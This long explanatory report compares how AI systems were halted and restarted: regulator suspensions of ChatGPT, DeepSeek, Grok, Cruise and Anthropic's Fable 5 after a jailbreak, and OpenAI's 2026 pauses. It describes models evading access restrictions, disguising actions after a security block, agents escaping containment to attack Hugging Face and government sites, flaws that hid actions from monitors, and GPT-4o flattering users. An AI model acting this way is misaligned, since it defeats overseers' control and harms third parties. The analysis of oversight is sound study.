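On March 20, 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). On March 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not check users' ages. The order relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets an authority limit data processing temporarily. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

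Twelve days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet seven conditions and suspended the halt from the day the company met them. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let users and non-users object to that use, name a valid legal basis for the training, and make users in Italy declare their age. Slower work, such as a proper system for verifying ages, had later deadlines.

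ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block began. OpenAI had written to the Garante describing its changes, which the Garante welcomed. Most of the conditions were easy to check, since anyone could open the site and find the new privacy notice, the objection form and the age question. It was harder to tell whether they worked. A child could enter a false date of birth, and no one could tell from the form whether OpenAI left an objector's data out of training. The Garante partly addressed this by reserving the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, should OpenAI carry out the conditions badly.

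The investigation continued after the restart. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after ChatGPT's return, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

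### DeepSeek in South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's privacy commission soon asked how the company handled personal data. On February 15, DeepSeek followed the commission's recommendation and removed the app from Korean app stores, acknowledging that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The halt was only partial, because people who had already installed the app could keep using it and the website stayed open. This limited the number of new users but left existing ones exposed to any problems the commission might find in how DeepSeek handled their data.

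The commission examined the app and reported in April that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a Beijing company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped the transfers on April 10, after the commission raised the matter. The commission also told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts deleted, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish a privacy policy in Korean.

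Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. The commission had investigated the fault itself, which the Garante had not done before ChatGPT returned, but DeepSeek did not have to report on all the corrections until after the app was back. An outsider also could not easily confirm that the data had been deleted, because it had already reached another company's servers in China.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

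Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines later that week, under powers to block online services that carry unlawful material. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices that month and complained that the company, in its answers, relied on users to report abuse. Users could get around the blocks fairly easily with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

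All three countries restored access within about three weeks. The Philippines announced its decision on January 21, after xAI promised to change the tool. Malaysia followed on January 23, and its regulator announced that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent it a letter listing the company's measures. Officials there called the return conditional and threatened a new block if they found further violations.

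None of the three governments published test results. Reuters reporters tested Grok in late January, using photographs of themselves and colleagues. They asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not consented, and Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts. The reporters worked in the United States and Britain, so Grok's restrictions may have been stricter in Southeast Asia, and its public posts on X had improved. But a regulator could have run the same test with a few volunteers in an afternoon before lifting its block.

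### Cruise in California

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, repaired its software but never regained its permits. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

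The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, both of which are grounds for suspension under state rules. According to the department, Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had meant the video to show the dragging and had not described it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with some showings. The firm found no proof of a plan to deceive, but blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators. Later that year, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000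 fine.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone could hardly have confirmed that the change worked, because by the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles without a failure. The department would have had to rely heavily on Cruise's simulations and records, which made the dispute over the video more damaging than a single bad meeting would normally be.

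The department gave Cruise steps to follow but set no end date, and would reinstate the permits only when it was satisfied with the company's response. Cruise tried to return in stages elsewhere, starting with human drivers in Phoenix in spring 2024. In December 2024, 413 days after the suspension, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition. The suspension was probably one cause among several, since General Motors had already spent more than $10 billion on the business.

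A company can also halt its own service before a regulator does. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox paused its driverless cars after a minor collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, recalled their software and resumed within about a month. The comparison is loose because the collision was far less serious, but Zoox also did not have to regain a regulator's trust.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

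On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and block the answers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

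Two days later, Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies also contacted the government.

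The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down in a call at 1 p.m., without any details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. all users had lost access.

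Anthropic objected the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It warned that governments would stop nearly all new model releases if they applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

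Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak added little. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

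Administration officials gave a different account. They said Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that was true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant. As Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders cannot check this account against Anthropic's.

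### Several reasons, several ways to end the halt

Officials gave different reasons for the halt, and each implied a different restart condition. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic could reduce that risk by better controlling who used them. Nolan (2026) reported that concern about unauthorized Chinese access was one of the motives. The jailbreak required a technical fix. But one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026), a condition Anthropic could not meet by changing its model.

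Others blamed the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the halt would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The complaint about seriousness at least had an obvious remedy in closer cooperation.

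On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to provide the criteria and timetable for restoring access and to name who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The AI Kill Switch Act of Ted Lieu, one of the four, also has no conditions for resuming.

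### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he kept the power to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was not clear how the company had addressed the concerns.

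Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This order makes sense if the danger came mainly from who was using the model, because the government could check a list of organizations but not the general public. Many of those organizations also defend important computer systems, so they had the most to lose from a long halt.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50). Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through are too vague to help an attacker, and it also monitors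 users for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after this repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is good evidence for the restart, though it comes from the company that wanted it. It also complicates the case for the halt, because it means that government testers thought highly even of the safeguards that the jailbreak had got past. Anthropic expects people to find other ways past the safeguards and invited outside researchers to look for them.

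The repair, a new classifier, blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, the classifier hinders honest programmers, while a determined attacker could avoid it by using another company's model.

The classifier may not be the reason the halt ended. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick listed three promises by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None sets a measurable standard. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*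 found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that a government able to switch off its models at will could have deterred investors.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as less than optimal. Some European lawmakers saw the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

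### An untested legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The legal site Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chip technology to China. They suit an emergency because the department can send them without first publishing a rule. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

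According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in certain countries. The firm knows of no earlier case in which these powers were used to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

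It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as an export. A user in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on its servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau advised companies that remote access to software, without transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its answers, so access gives the technology away. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because the bureau's rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. It calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

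Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short halt can therefore end before a court reviews it, and the government can use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

### Did the authorities check the changes?

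| System | Trigger | Legal power | Restart conditions | Who checked them | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach and unlawful use of data | EU data protection law | Seven conditions with a deadline | The Garante, from OpenAI's letter | 28 days |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Concerns about data transfers | Recommendation by the privacy commission | Changes to transfers and privacy policy | The commission, partly after the return | 72 days, new downloads only |
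| Grok, Southeast Asia | Sexualized images of real people | Powers to block online services | Safeguards against such images | National regulators; no published tests | About 1 to 3 weeks |
| Cruise, California | A crash and disputed disclosures | State permit rules | Satisfying the department | Nobody, as the permits never returned | No return; service ended after 413 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | A reported jailbreak | Export controls | Three promises; no published test | CAISI, by Anthropic's account | 19 days, or 14 for approved Mythos users |

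One argument for these halts is that developers changed things they had left alone while their systems were running. The clearest example is DeepSeek, which stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine after the commission questioned the practice. Within weeks of the Italian order, OpenAI gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data. The evidence from Grok is weaker, because X had begun restricting image generation the day before Indonesia's block and was also under pressure from Britain and the EU. Anthropic did build its new classifier because of the halt, but by its own account the change prevented little harm.

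The opposite view is that authorities halt and restore AI systems on weak or secret evidence. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, stresses that the US government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and then disabled it within a day of a company's complaint. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and told the committee that the government assesses the risks of such models independently, but he did not produce the assessment.

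This criticism applies best to the halting of Fable 5 and the restoration of Grok. It doesn't fit California, which had a video of the crash, or Korea, whose commission published its findings. The restoration of Grok is harder to excuse than the halting of Fable 5. An authority that suspects a severe danger may have to act before it has good evidence, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes might have had the same cause. By the time of a restart, the authority has had days or weeks to run tests and can publish the results. The FAA eventually published a detailed account of the fault and the repair. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls without explaining what had made Fable 5 acceptable, so other developers could not learn what to fix in their own models.

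Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which could make the triggers for future halts clearer. Anthropic's proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on ease of use, since Anthropic described the technique as relatively simple. Its overall score would depend on how the scale weighs these two measures, which the companies have yet to settle. Because the companies also sell the models they would be scoring, a government that wanted to rely on the scale would need its own testers.

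## AI systems paused and restarted by their developers

The US government needed an untested reading of export law and Anthropic's cooperation to take Fable 5 offline. A developer can halt its own system by instructing its staff, and it already has the model, logs and engineers needed to investigate. But it then judges its own repair, often before outsiders know that anything went wrong. The fullest public record of repeated halts at one AI developer comes from OpenAI, which paused parts of its work repeatedly in 2026.

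### Restoring an earlier version

The simplest way to recover from a faulty update is to restore the previous version rather than repair the new one. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. It released the update anyway because its standard tests and user trials looked good, but none of those tests measured flattery.

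Millions of people had already used the earlier version, so OpenAI knew roughly what it was restoring. A hospital whose chatbot started giving wrong doses after an update could also restore the earlier version overnight. This works only if the update introduced the fault, and it loses whatever the update improved. It would not have solved OpenAI's problems in 2026, because those came with abilities the company wanted to keep, and some of the faults were in the computer systems around the models.

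### A long-running model returns to internal use

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff told the model to post the results of one experiment only to an internal chat channel. The experiment was based on a public contest whose rules asked for public entries, and the model spent an hour getting around a restriction on outside access so that it could submit one. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing.

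OpenAI paused internal use of the model, but the pause could not undo everything. Other contestants had seen the public entry before OpenAI withdrew it, and six later record-setting entries cite that entry.

OpenAI then turned the failures it had seen into new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. It reports, without giving figures, that the model behaved more safely in real use when it improved on these tests. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.

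OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps could still add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows a whole session. When the monitor detects that the model may be crossing a boundary, it pauses the session and alerts the user. The user, who is also the person waiting for the result, can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

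Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access.

OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 50% to 99%. Even if the safeguards had caught every unwanted action in 30 replays, that result would, by the rule of three, exclude only miss rates above about 10%, and only for situations like the ones replayed. The model also did not always misbehave in the same way in the replays, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect.

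The severity ratings are also debatable. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model tried, for no good reason, to access other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

By July 20, several weeks after the return, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had also been adjusting them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment makes the monitor slightly different from the one OpenAI tested, so the company would have to repeat the replay to know whether it still catches as much.

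### A narrow repair in early July

OpenAI restarted other work that month with worse results. Since May, agents in several training runs had been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate many of them. On July 4 their activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well models can attack software.

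On July 8, the day OpenAI records the rebuild as complete, agents regained contact with each other and access to the internet. Over the following days they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant an earlier finding was. In late May, another team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders repaired a damaged service and closed some security holes, but did not ask why so many agents were looking for holes.

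### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

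OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

OpenAI raised a separate concern on August 7, when it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, many Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This order was useful as well as cautious, because OpenAI needed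 that research to judge whether anything else could resume.

Some restart conditions were easier to check than others. A workload could resume when it met the new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet, which an engineer can verify. OpenAI would hold the largest run until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it did not publish what kind of evidence it needed or how much.

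OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues as long as the models run, which gives the company a lasting reason to monitor less. OpenAI has not published the total cost of the delays. Forlini reports that outside experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

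The two-week pause had ended by August 18, before OpenAI released its technical report. Forlini wrote that without details of the attack, it was difficult to say whether the new protocols were adequate. The report and an independent investigation both appeared on August 26.

OpenAI last commented clearly on the largest run that same day, when it said the run remained on hold. Training of other advanced models has since stopped and resumed, and OpenAI has released models under the Astra name. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the held run was for a later model, so these events do not show whether it has begun. As of early December 2026, that is still not publicly clear.

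### An alert without a stop

When an agent in training reached a public chatbot on September 20, the new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving its most serious alerts applied to this one, staff exceeded it by about two hours.

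On September 25 OpenAI widened the halt to training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and other public products kept running. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and said it expected to pause again. Outsiders cannot check the company's confidence, but its other two conditions, validating its fixes and completing further red-teaming, were more concrete.

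OpenAI will never resume the run that caused the trouble, and plans to start a new one with more alignment training. It had earlier retired the research model behind the July attack. In both cases the company chose to restart the activity without the original model. This is the more cautious choice when a fault may come from training, because continuing the same run would keep whatever behavior the model had already learned.

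Other training resumed on October 1, six days after OpenAI announced the wider halt. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

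This test was better evidence than a replay, because the agents were looking for new failures. The flaws they found also show that the test could detect real problems. It resembled testing the 787's battery box by causing a failure on purpose, but AI models, unlike battery fires, can get better at finding flaws with each generation. OpenAI's agents were a reasonable stand-in for the models it was about to train, but a later model may find flaws that they missed.

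OpenAI made the decision at each restart, and important information reached the public only later:

| Work restarted | Published restart condition | Main evidence | Still unpublished when work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model, several weeks before July 20 | None | Replay of known failures | The pause itself |
| Cybersecurity evaluations, early July | None | Repairs to one internal service | The incident |
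| Training of models meant for release, by August 18 | Stronger monitoring and security | Hardened and attacked research systems | The technical report and the independent investigation |
| Training of the most capable models, October 1 | Validated fixes and more red-teaming | Agents' attempts to break out | The red-teaming results, until October 23 |

The number of pauses depends on which halts are counted. Forlini called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety, and Condon called the September pause its second. Neither count includes the long-running model, whose use OpenAI paused after it was built, or the evaluations that stopped and restarted in early July.

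### Failed fixes or uncovered faults?

A new incident could mean that the last repair had failed or that it had never applied to the part that broke, and OpenAI has had incidents of both kinds.

OpenAI had applied the safeguards built for the long-running model only to internal use of that model. They did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations of other models that led to the Hugging Face attack. A repair to one system can work as intended and still leave similar systems unprotected.

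The repair in early July failed, since the agents regained the same abilities within days. It closed particular holes but didn't address why the agents were looking for them. In the evaluation behind the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and tried riskier methods the longer they worked. It has since expanded training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely, which addresses a cause that rebuilding the service could not have removed.

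OpenAI's safeguards partly failed in September. The company had introduced controls in August to isolate risky work from the internet, but the agent found a gap in its restrictions. Monitoring detected the problem quickly, but the mechanism that should have acted on the alert did not. OpenAI had repaired detection without making sure that it led to a halt.

Some incidents disclosed after the August measures are not evidence of whether those measures worked, because they happened earlier. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. An intrusion into an Australian government website took place in June but became public in September. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Ordering these events by disclosure date would make it look as if many new failures had followed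 the August measures.

The models' continued attempts to escape are a harder problem. 北京商报 reports that the run halted in September already penalized such attempts, but the agent still made one. If training cannot reliably remove this tendency, safety depends on barriers and monitors, and any gap in them could lead to an incident. The September incident, an unauthorized conversation with a chatbot, did less harm than the July attack on another company's servers. That is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

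### The case for letting developers lead

A developer can react faster than any public authority. In September, an OpenAI employee saw the alert within about 18 minutes. A regulator would have learned of the incident only when the company reported it.

A developer can also halt its work more selectively. OpenAI reviewed its workloads one by one and gave safety research priority, whereas the US export directive led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models from all users worldwide. Selective halts are less disruptive, so a company can justify them on weaker evidence.

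Knowledge of the system matters most during the investigation. OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning, trace their behaviour back through months of training and compare the same model under different conditions. In one comparison, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An outside agency would need the developer's help to run that experiment.

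Limited use also reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the long-running model's unwanted behaviour, which appeared only when staff gave it real work. The company could then pause the model, build new tests and try again with a small group. As with natalizumab, waiting for complete knowledge before allowing any use might have meant never gaining that knowledge. Unlike the drug's patients, however, Hugging Face and its customers had never agreed to the risk.

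Finally, a company that controls its own restarts has less reason to hide faults than one that fears an indefinite suspension, a fear that *ARC-2* describes as a danger. OpenAI itself disclosed the problems with its long-running model and the September escape. It also held back its largest run for weeks, which makes it harder to argue that the pauses were only for show.

### The critics' case

Critics first object that there was no stated standard for resuming work. OpenAI published what it had changed, but not how well the changes had to perform. A company that sets its pass mark after seeing the results, or never states one, can treat any result as a pass. Conditions such as being "confident" are circular in the same way as "adequate safeguards", discussed earlier.

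The same company also chose the tests, ran them and rated the failures. On July 20, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model's successful return, and the next day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The first announcement was not false, but anyone who took it to mean that OpenAI had its agents under control would have been wrong.

The critics' most damaging evidence is that OpenAI's protections were not running in the July evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents within three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for part of this, which is that a test of how dangerous a model can be has to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, or the test will underestimate the danger.

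But that explanation does not account for the lack of monitoring. Monitoring an agent does not stop it from showing what it can do. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs but had not extended those monitors to these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the investigators improved the monitors with hindsight from the same incident. Even so, the most dangerous tests had less supervision than ordinary use, although they needed more.

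The July attack also weakens the claim that developers know their systems best. Agents had been exchanging messages for about two months, and some staff had seen signs of it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Developers have access to more information than anyone else, but it is useful only if someone reviews it and tells the people who make decisions.

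Competition adds pressure to resume, which is why The Next Web doubted that the Astra slowdown would last. In August Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic also paused some training that summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, so OpenAI was not alone in facing the disadvantages of caution.

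These criticisms show that outsiders had no good way of telling whether any particular restart after July was a mistake. The most direct remedy is to let someone other than the developer examine the evidence before work resumes.

### Outside assessors

Outsiders have so far mostly examined OpenAI's incidents after the fact. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the July attack. Two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Using data that OpenAI shared, METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigation gave the public an independent measure of the attack's scale, but it appeared after OpenAI had resumed training its models meant for release, so the public could not use it to judge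 that restart.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They reported on October 22 that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Reuters noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed.

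On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

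| | METR staff at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Access similar to an employee's | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, with narrow redactions | Their own reports, with confidential material removed |
| What the company can do | Redact, but not veto | Redact, and request a delay |
| How they can object to a restart | By raising it with the company or publishing | By raising it with the company or publishing |

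Anthropic compares its METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop, while METR has to persuade the company or the public. Under OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, only the company's leaders can veto a training run.

An assessor's published objections may come too late to affect a restart. In September, OpenAI went from incident to restart in 11 days. At that pace, a critical report that OpenAI asked an assessor to hold for two weeks would appear after training had resumed. A delay can be justified because describing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, but the assessor could still say publicly whether it had verified the repair.

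The agreed scope of an assessment matters as much as the right to publish it. In July the danger arose in evaluations that OpenAI's own monitors did not cover, and an assessor assigned only to training runs or finished products could have missed it too. Transluce showed the value of looking elsewhere before it became an embedded assessor, when it reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the report. Transluce will now see more of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI will be able to redact confidential parts of what Transluce publishes.

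METR now works inside both companies, so it can notice when one resumes on evidence the other would consider too weak. It could also overlook the same kind of fault in both. OpenAI's use of four assessors reduces that risk if they examine some of the same evidence, but reduces it less if each examines a different part of the company.

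## Trading halts and what their records show

Trading halts on stock exchanges give outsiders much more to study than companies' pauses of their own AI models, which are few and offer little evidence about each case. Exchanges' circuit breakers follow rules fixed in advance, some trip many times a year, and the exchanges record every trade before and after a halt. Regulators have used these records to rewrite the rules for restarting trading as well as for halting it.

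### Two American rules

The US market-wide breaker tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and compares it with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
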